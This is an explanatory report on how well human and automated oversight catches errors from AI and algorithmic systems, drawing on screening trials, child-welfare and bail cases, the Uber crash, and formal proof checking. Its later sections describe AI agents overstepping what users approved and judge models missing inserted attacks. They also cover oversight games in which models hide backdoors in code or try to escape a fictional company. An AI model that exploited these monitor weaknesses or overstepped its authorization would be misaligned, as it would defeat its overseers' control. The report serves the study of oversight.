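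The usual remedy is to choose some of the drafts for review at random. Suppose the insurance company picks 900 drafts by score and 100 at random. With four isolated misreadings a day among 100,000 drafts, reviewers would catch one in the random part about every 500 days. But if a storm brings in thousands of similar claims and the system misreads 3,650 of them in one day, reviewers have an 84% chance of catching at least one. Random review therefore protects reasonably well against many confident errors at once, but poorly against a few a day.

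### When partial review is enough

One response to the shortage of reviewers' time is to review only some outputs. Newman and colleagues describe two extremes in software. StrongDM, a security company, tells its agents that people must not review code, while guidelines from the open-source operating system Debian require human review of every change. Passi and Singh take a middle position. They point out that agents lose much of their value if users have to review every action, and they want builders to decide where a deliberate pause is worth the delay.

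Cost is a good reason to reject universal review in many cases. If a shift costs the insurance company $300, reading one draft costs $1.25. Random review catches one failure per 20,000 drafts read, so each catch costs $25,000, whether reviewers read 1% of drafts or all of them. That is too much if the typical failure is a wrong claim number on a letter, but worthwhile if it is a wrongful refusal of urgent surgery that does $100,000 of harm. With the risk score that finds two failures in 1,000 drafts, each catch costs $625.

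Random review can also detect a rise in the failure rate, even when it catches too few failures to justify its cost. If the rate jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the daily sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 failures, and reviewers will catch about five on the first day. Finding no failures in 300 drafts before release cannot reveal this jump, because it happens afterwards. By the end of that day, though, about 1,000 customers will have received a faulty decision, and detecting the rise helps them only if the company can still remedy the errors.

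Partial review is therefore enough when a failure does little harm, or when someone will notice it in time to undo it. A customer who is underpaid by $200 will probably complain, and the company can send the rest. Customers have less reason to report overpayments, so the company needs to check a sample of payments to find them. In software, a team can often restore the previous version after a faulty change, but that won't make a password secret again if the faulty version made it public.

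Where nobody can undo the harm, the company can select drafts for review by their consequences instead of by how likely they are to be wrong. This avoids the problem of confident errors, because a draft that refuses urgent surgery is selected however sure the system seems. If 500 of the day's drafts refuse urgent treatment, reviewers can read all of them in just over two shifts at two minutes each. At 10 minutes each, the work would take fewer than 11 shifts, compared with the 417 needed to read every draft for two minutes.

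Some serious consequences are hard to predict, however. Almost any method of choosing what to review would class a routine letter as low-risk, even if it gave the wrong deadline for an appeal, and the customer might discover the mistake only after losing the right to appeal.

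## How has human oversight worked in medicine, public agencies and driving?

Radiologists tested selective review in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. An AI system scored breast scans for risk, and only the highest-scoring scans got a second reading. The radiologists found more cancers this way than when two of them read every scan without AI, and they did 44% fewer readings.

Oversight has gone less well elsewhere. In Kentucky, judges' uneven use of risk scores widened a racial gap in jailing. In Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the operator supervising it was looking at her phone. Mistakes in these cases had real consequences, unlike those in most laboratory experiments, but few of the cases provide a direct measure of how well people corrected the machine.

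### How AI and radiologists divided the work in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with AI-supported reading at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software randomly assigned each woman's scan to one of the two methods. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read, so the same 16 radiologists read scans for both methods.

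In the AI group, the system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of all scans. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists first read the scan without the marks. They had instructions to recall women for more tests if their scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm. The AI could not recall or clear anyone by itself.

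The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This approach uses the same tendency that led students to miss cancerous blood cells when such cells were rare. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found a cancer in one of every 14 scans that scored 10 and about one of every 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

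### More cancers found with less reading

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which add the interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

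| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

This is strong evidence that the AI-supported method found more cancers with less work. The evidence that it reduced interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the 12% difference as a benefit, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but it did not show a decrease.

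AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing and would have been caught in the next screening round. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Finding harmless cancers would also raise the 80.5% figure, because every cancer found counts as a success.

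Hernström and colleagues point out that the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are especially likely to be harmless. That is reassuring, but Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why the trial does not measure how well people corrected the AI

Suppose two clinics each find 80 of 100 cancers. In the first, the AI marks 80 of the cancers, and the radiologists accept all of these marks but find none of the 20 it missed. In the second, the AI marks 65, and the radiologists wrongly dismiss 5 of these but find 20 of the 35 it missed. The overall detection rate is therefore the same whether radiologists catch none of the AI's misses or 57% of them.

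The MASAI trial compared one combination of AI scores, AI marks and radiologists with two radiologists working without AI. It had no group with AI alone or with a single radiologist working without AI, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the AI and how much from people correcting it.

The radiologists didn't always follow the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women whose scans it had placed in the riskiest 1%. At the interim analysis, they had recalled 189 of 490 such women, and 136 of those had cancer. If the other 301 were all healthy, recalling them too would have raised false alarms in the AI group by about half. But if some had cancer, the radiologists had overridden correct warnings. Judging those decisions requires following up the women who weren't recalled.

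Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team is now running the same AI on scans from the group that didn't use it, to look more closely at the radiologists' role. For scans that score 10, both groups had two readers, so a difference in missed cancers would probably come from seeing the AI's output. For lower scores, the comparison will be harder to interpret because the AI group also had one fewer reader.

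### A German study that counted corrections

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) recorded cases where radiologists corrected the AI and cases where the AI corrected radiologists. They followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use AI-supported software.

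The AI tagged scans that looked clearly normal. It raised an alert about a highly suspicious scan only after a radiologist had judged it normal. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the alert.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In these cases, the AI was correcting the radiologists. Nobody yet knows whether they were right to reject the other 1,156, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out with two to three years of follow-up.

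The radiologists also caught some cancers that the AI had missed. The AI tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, but 8,032 of them still went to panels of radiologists for discussion. The panels recalled 1,905 of these women, of whom 20 had cancer. The other 1,885 recalls were false alarms.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the AI tagged as normal. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the group without AI, instead of 17.6% more, and it would have recalled 15% fewer women. This is evidence for letting the AI clear some scans, although radiologists found cancers in 20 women whose scans it had tagged as normal.

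Radiologists may also be able to find more than those 20 cancers when they read carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag. When neither radiologist used the AI software, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI would have tagged as normal. That is 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. At the higher rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 such cancers instead of 20.

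The numbers are small, so chance could explain much of this difference. The two sets of scans may also have differed, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for this habit, but the rates above are unadjusted. Still, one would expect this pattern if a "normal" tag made people look less carefully.

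### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study how people respond to wrong risk scores on the job. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed in care outside the home, investigation was "mandatory", though a worker could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

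Because of the fault, the tool read some records as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. The fault was in effect an accidental version of a test in which someone hides known errors among real cases.

The workers were good at making up for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers chose well. When a call should have been a mandatory investigation, workers were about as likely to investigate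 it even if the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

The workers were much worse at compensating for scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool had wrongly labelled as mandatory to investigate, compared with 66% of all calls with that label. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates. Some families therefore probably faced an investigation that a correct score would have spared them.

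The workers could correct for an error without noticing it. Someone who hears an alarming call and looks up the family's history may decide to investigate whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had shown the data behind each score. This implies that the workers made many good decisions without discovering that the tool was broken. Finding such a fault requires comparing the tool's inputs with the original records across many cases.

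The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because it is only a prediction. Most displayed scores were equal or close to it, and some differences arose because information about a family changed after the call. But the later investigations support the same conclusion, so the workers were probably responding to real signs of need.

### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Supporters expected the scores to reduce jailing sharply. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, later studies found a much smaller effect or none, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations.

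Those studies also show that overriding a score does not necessarily correct it or make decisions fairer. In Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns widened the racial gap in jailing, though some of those judges may have had good reasons in individual cases.

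In Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, members of the public read short written profiles of defendants. Seeing a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate. Even with the score, they predicted less accurately than the score did alone, and they could not tell how accurate the score was.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) analysed a field trial in Wisconsin that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score in each case. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. But replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate, which is a reason for judges not to defer to it.

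The judge may have done better than Green and Chen's participants because of experience, or because the judge knew things about each case that the score left out. The participants' profiles contained mostly the same facts as the score, so they had little basis for correcting it. The two studies also used different scores and measured accuracy differently, and one judge can't represent all judges. Wang and Baiocchi add that the researchers found no sign that seeing the score in one case affected the judge's later decisions, though the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

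People may also correct errors mainly in the direction they already prefer. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient. The hotline workers, by contrast, corrected scores that were too low more than scores that were too high.

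One possible explanation is that the judges leaned towards shorter sentences and the hotline workers towards protecting a child who might be in danger. If so, an organisation that tests its reviewers only with errors in one direction could badly misjudge how well they correct errors in the other.

### The operator in the Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system made a mistake.

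The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking at her phone and turned back to the road only about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

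The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber could check recordings of its operators after their trips but rarely did, so an operator who spent her shifts looking at her phone could go unnoticed as long as nothing went wrong.

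Uber had also removed a safeguard some months before the crash, when it stopped putting a second employee in its test cars. The board found that this gave the operator more to do and took away someone who might have made up for her inattention.

A second person might have prevented this crash, but nobody can know, and two people can become complacent together. Uber later put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention. Because it made several changes at once and fatal crashes are rare, we can't tell from its later record which changes helped.

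The Uber case is better evidence of how human oversight can fail than of how often it fails. Operators may have prevented many other crashes, which an investigation of a single death does not count.

### Which differences between the cases mattered?

The cases differ in what people knew, how long they had, what they could do, what they learned afterwards, and how often the machine was wrong.

| | Breast screening | Child-welfare hotline | Pretrial release | Uber test car |
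|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The scan itself and any symptoms the woman reported | The call and the county's records | The case file and hearing | A view of the road |
| Time | Usually under two minutes, with the option to look again | Enough to look up records | Often a short hearing | A few seconds |
| Authority | Final decision on recall | Supervisor's approval needed to decline the highest scores | Final decision | Could brake or steer at any time |
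| Frequency of errors | Many false alarms among high scores, few missed cancers | Small errors common, large ones less so | Many predictions wrong, but hard to tell which | Dangerous errors rare |
| Feedback | Test results for women recalled | Outcomes of calls investigated | Outcomes for defendants released | Little review of recordings |

No study changed one of these features while holding the rest constant across all four settings, so the table alone can't show what caused oversight to succeed or fail. But some explanations have better support than others.

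The evidence is strongest for the value of independent information. The hotline workers' decisions matched the correct scores more closely than they matched the scores on their screens, so the workers must have relied on something other than the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the correct history was still visible in the county's records. The study can't separate the effect of those records from that of the call itself, but a worker with neither could not have known which scores to doubt.

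People also have to use the information available to them. The Uber operator only had to look up to see the road. The board concluded that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching it, which supports inattention as a cause in this case. Her inattention was more dangerous because she had so little time, whereas a radiologist who looks away for five seconds can look at the scan again.

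De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that having time to inspect the records helped workers in Allegheny County, but they could not test this. In the German study, radiologists spent less time on scans tagged as normal, but this doesn't show that spending less time made them miss cancers.

The judges and the Uber operator had plenty of authority, so a lack of it does not explain what went wrong. It is less clear how much harm a partial limit on authority does. Among calls that met the standard for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the hotline tool was introduced. Workers may have been responding to the high scores or trying to avoid asking a supervisor. Comparing calls just below and just above the mandatory threshold would help separate these explanations, because their scores would be nearly the same.

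How often errors occur probably matters too. Experiments show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the Uber crash fits that pattern. The Swedish trial concentrated second readings on scans where cancer was much more common. This may have helped the radiologists stay alert, but it also ensured that two people saw the scans most likely to contain cancer. The published comparison can't separate the two effects.

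Feedback may also help, but this is unproven. The AI group in Sweden had found 20% more cancers than the other group at the interim analysis and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI better and trusted it more as they saw test results for the women they had recalled. Chance could also explain the increase. Lång and colleagues warned in their interim analysis that growing confidence in such a system could turn into over-reliance.

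Feedback in these fields is also uneven. Radiologists learn fairly soon whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but a cancer they missed may take two years to appear. A judge can find out whether a released defendant came back to court, but never what a jailed defendant would have done if released. People who get feedback mostly on one kind of decision may get better at avoiding one kind of error while continuing to make the other.

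Experience may also matter. The hotline workers had learned to assess calls before the county gave them a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would correct wrong scores as reliably. The county could test this by giving both groups the same past calls, some with deliberately wrong scores. If the newer workers followed the wrong scores more often, it might help to train new hires to assess calls without the tool before they start using it.

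## Can automated checkers help human oversight keep up?

When an AI system produces more than people can read, software can do some of the checking. At the insurance company, an ordinary program can confirm that a payment doesn't exceed the policy's limit. A second AI model can read each draft and judge whether a refusal is justified. A model can also find the relevant clause, set out the arguments for and against paying, and leave the decision to a human reviewer.

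Each kind of checker leaves people with different work. Someone has to make sure the program contains the right limit. With an AI judge, people decide what it should block and handle the cases it refers to them. An AI assistant leaves every decision to a person, so it helps with volume only if it makes each decision faster.

### Checking against a formal rule

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and following the argument would take far longer.

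Nobody had to read the proof, because Alpöge released it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

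A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and several checkers confirmed that the proof was valid. People still had to check that the formal statement in Mathlib was the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

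That step is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is 3 or more. A short version in Lean looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little damage, because Lean would reject any attempt to prove the false statement. Making the statement too weak would be worse, because Lean would accept a valid proof of something less important than the intended theorem.

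In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Confirming the statement can also take a lot of work. One recent AI-written proof, of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. Still, those lines are a small part of the 250,000 or more that the statement draws on.

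Formal checking can now keep up with AI output because AI can write the formal proofs too. Hales reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

### Why most work has no such checker

Formal checking requires an exact definition of a correct result, which exists for some software. For compression, an obvious requirement is that unpacking a compressed file returns the original. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how an AI converted a widely used file-compression library into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Passing a batch of tests would only put a limit on the failure rate, but a proof rules out any failure of the property it covers.

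Cost used to be another obstacle. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so companies did it only in critical areas, such as cryptography. AI can lower that cost, but someone still has to define what "correct" means.

The insurance company could do this for parts of its work. A program could calculate the deadline for an appeal and catch a letter that gave the wrong one, even if every risk score for the letter was low. But no program can settle whether a slow leak counts as "sudden damage" if the policy doesn't define the phrase. People disagree about such cases, and courts sometimes have to decide them.

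A formal check also can't show that a system's input data is accurate. The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County could have applied its formula correctly and still produced wrong scores, because it read some records as zeros.

### AI judges in service

When no exact rule exists for checking work, companies increasingly use one model to judge another. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a model approves or blocks an agent's actions. In an early version, as Anthropic described it, a fast filter flagged actions that looked risky, and the model then reviewed those more slowly, reasoning before it decided. The judging model received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

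The second review reduced false alarms. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in a set of 52 overstepping actions, the share that got through rose from about 7% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A formal rule could not have determined whether the user had agreed either, because that depends on what the user meant.

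Users can change what the judge trusts and what it blocks. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the judge makes errors at the rates above. The judge would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed those 48, about one in six would be dangerous, which is much easier to catch than one in 1,000. But she would never see the other two dangerous actions, and she might approve some that the judge had correctly blocked. In Yan's experiment, people approved nearly half of the excessive actions that a model referred to them.

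#### What happened in flagged sessions

Anthropic analyzed real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live service's database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones.

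These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and most sessions never get flagged, so they aren't the rates of serious harm in ordinary use. Comparing them could also mislead, because Anthropic didn't publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode. For example, if the monitoring flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of automatically checked ones, then 6.3 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions would be flagged and seriously harmful, compared with 7.2 of every 10,000 automatically checked ones. Auto mode would look worse, although the published percentages would be the same.

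Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or in how careful they were. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model did the grading, and it may have missed some of the same actions that the judge wrongly allowed, which would make auto mode seem safer than it was.

The experiment in which testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89% avoids most of these problems, because both faced the same commands. Together, the two results make it likely that the judge is safer than a user who approves prompts out of habit, but they don't show that it is safer than a careful user. Anthropic called the early version "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action carefully.

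#### What an outside test added

Apollo Research spent two weeks testing the judge by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the judge, mainly by giving it more information about the files and systems it was protecting. Apollo then retested the judge on attacks Anthropic had seen and others it had not, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

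The unseen attacks are a better test of whether the judge improved generally, because Anthropic could have fixed the others one by one. On the unseen set, the updated judge caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12 in every 100 attacks, it would now miss about 8.

But Apollo designed the attacks to find the judge's weak points, so their mix doesn't match what agents do at work. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. The true rate could be lower, because most agents aren't under attack, or higher, because an agent that oversteps while trying to help may look more reasonable than an obvious attack.

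### What a second checker adds

A company whose automated judge misses 10% of failures might add a second that also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the second judge catches 9 of every 10 failures the first misses, and only 1 in 100 failures gets past both. If they miss exactly the same failures, the second judge catches no additional failures.

Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. If each misses a share *q* of failures, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

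share missed by both = *q*² + *ρ* × *q* × (1 − *q*).

With *q* at 10%, the results for 100 failures are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Extra failures the second judge catches | Failures that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.21 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.56 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 |

The two middle correlations come from real models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

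The correlation of 0.21 comes from ten judges, which Hossain and colleagues made by giving five smaller models two kinds of instructions each. They calculate how much independent evidence *n* judges provide as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation. By this formula, the ten judges provide only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. A manager who treated their unanimous vote as ten separate opinions would be much too confident.

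Choosing judges from different companies may not help. Among the leading models, errors were about as strongly correlated between companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

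This also distorts grading, because a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster decision models at grading work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

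Hossain and colleagues did find pairs of models with nearly independent errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller one. But a second judge also has to be good at the task, and the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A majority vote of 11 leading and smaller models was right in 91.5% of cases, while a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was right in 93.3%.

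All these correlations come from test questions, so they may not apply to insurance claims or dangerous commands. A company would need to measure how often its own judges miss the same failures. It should include its human reviewers in that measurement, because people and models can miss the same things, as the testers and the automated check did in the Claude Code experiment.

### Helping a person to judge

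An AI system could help the reviewer judge work she couldn't assess alone, rather than replace her. In a method called debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. This is meant to make flaws easier for the judge to recognise, because each model can point out the other's.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested debates in which two AI models argued assigned sides of a question for three rounds, and a third read the arguments and chose between them. On questions that often attract false answers, judges with greater general ability did better, while more capable debaters did not win more often. This encouraging result suggests that improving the judge may help even when the debaters are very persuasive. However, the judges' ability made little difference on another set of questions. The researchers also used no human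 judges, and they assumed that the debaters would oppose each other rather than cooperate to deceive the judge.

#### When the overseer is less capable

Debate was one of four games that Engels and colleagues used to study what happens as an AI system becomes more capable than its overseer. They gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess. If *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

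1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An opponent rated 400 points higher leaves the overseer with 9%.

A model's rating in a game also depends on its general ability. Engels and colleagues assumed that a model below some level of ability is too weak to play well, that above this level its rating rises linearly with ability, and that the rating eventually levels off. They measured general ability with ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

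They then estimated how well oversight would work if the system's general rating were 400 points above the first overseer's. They allowed a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. The estimates below use the number of steps that gives the best chance of success in each game.

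| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate barely helps at this gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. That baseline also makes debate look far better than the others. Success generally fell further as the gap grew.

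The effect of ability differed between games. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from extra ability than overseers did, mainly because more capable models produced working hidden faults more often. They were no better at keeping the overseer from finding those faults.

These percentages are poor estimates of the chance that oversight fails in a real company. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, and the games were short and simple. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, and in Wargames another model decided whether the AI had escaped. Real overseers can also limit what a system can access, which may matter more than outwitting it.

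The general pattern is more believable than the exact numbers. If a system keeps improving and its overseer doesn't, the overseer will probably catch less. People don't become much more capable from one model release to the next, so they may rely more and more on AI help, which can itself be wrong.

### Who checks the checker?

Even Lean has had serious faults. In July 2026, Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops the language, announced a repair to the kernel because a malicious program could make it accept a proof of a false statement (*The Lean Language Reference*, 2026). A separately written checker didn't have this fault but had another, and the person who discovered the kernel's fault showed that a single proof could exploit both.

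Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language. Using several versions therefore protects well against accidental bugs, but less well against someone who looks for a fault in each version.

For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. That result relies on set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. People can't check 17 million lines, but they can study a small checker and its assumptions, then use it on any number of proofs.

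Nobody can do the same for an AI judge. A second model can grade its verdicts, but it may share the judge's blind spots, and so might a third. Eventually, people have to decide a sample of cases themselves, including some that the judge approved. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that the judges share. For the insurance company, this means paying experienced claims handlers to review some drafts without seeing the judges' verdicts.

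### Is it still human oversight?

A judge that blocks an action while nobody watches is a form of control under Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight. It becomes part of human oversight when people monitor how well it works and can correct it. A Claude Code user can change the judge's rules or turn it off, but she can't know when to do so if she never examines what it allowed.

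People also don't need to understand a mathematical result to be sure it is correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote of presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. A valid proof establishes a theorem whether or not anyone understands it. An insurance decision is different, because a customer who appeals is asking whether the reasons for the refusal were good, and somebody at the company has to be able to answer.

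The law sometimes requires human review, however accurate an automated checker is. Where Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a remote identification separately, a company can't replace one of them with a second model. Companies have more freedom with most other decisions. If one model refuses a customer's claim and another approves the refusal, people may still oversee the two models by studying their combined error rate, but no person has overseen the decision on that claim.

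## How can an organisation show that its oversight works after release?

To show that its oversight works, an organisation has to measure what reviewers catch in ordinary use. Assigning people to review the system's output can satisfy a rule that requires human review, but it doesn't show whether they catch anything. The organisation also has to repeat the measurement when the system, the staff or the workload changes, and decide in advance which results would make it stop using the system.

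### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that such policies can do harm. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot catch an algorithm's mistakes in the way policymakers assume. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable without fixing it. It also helps the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid responsibility when it harms someone, because a person was supposed to prevent the harm.

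The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared people's tax records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency, and often sent them debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without properly reviewing them.

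Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process.

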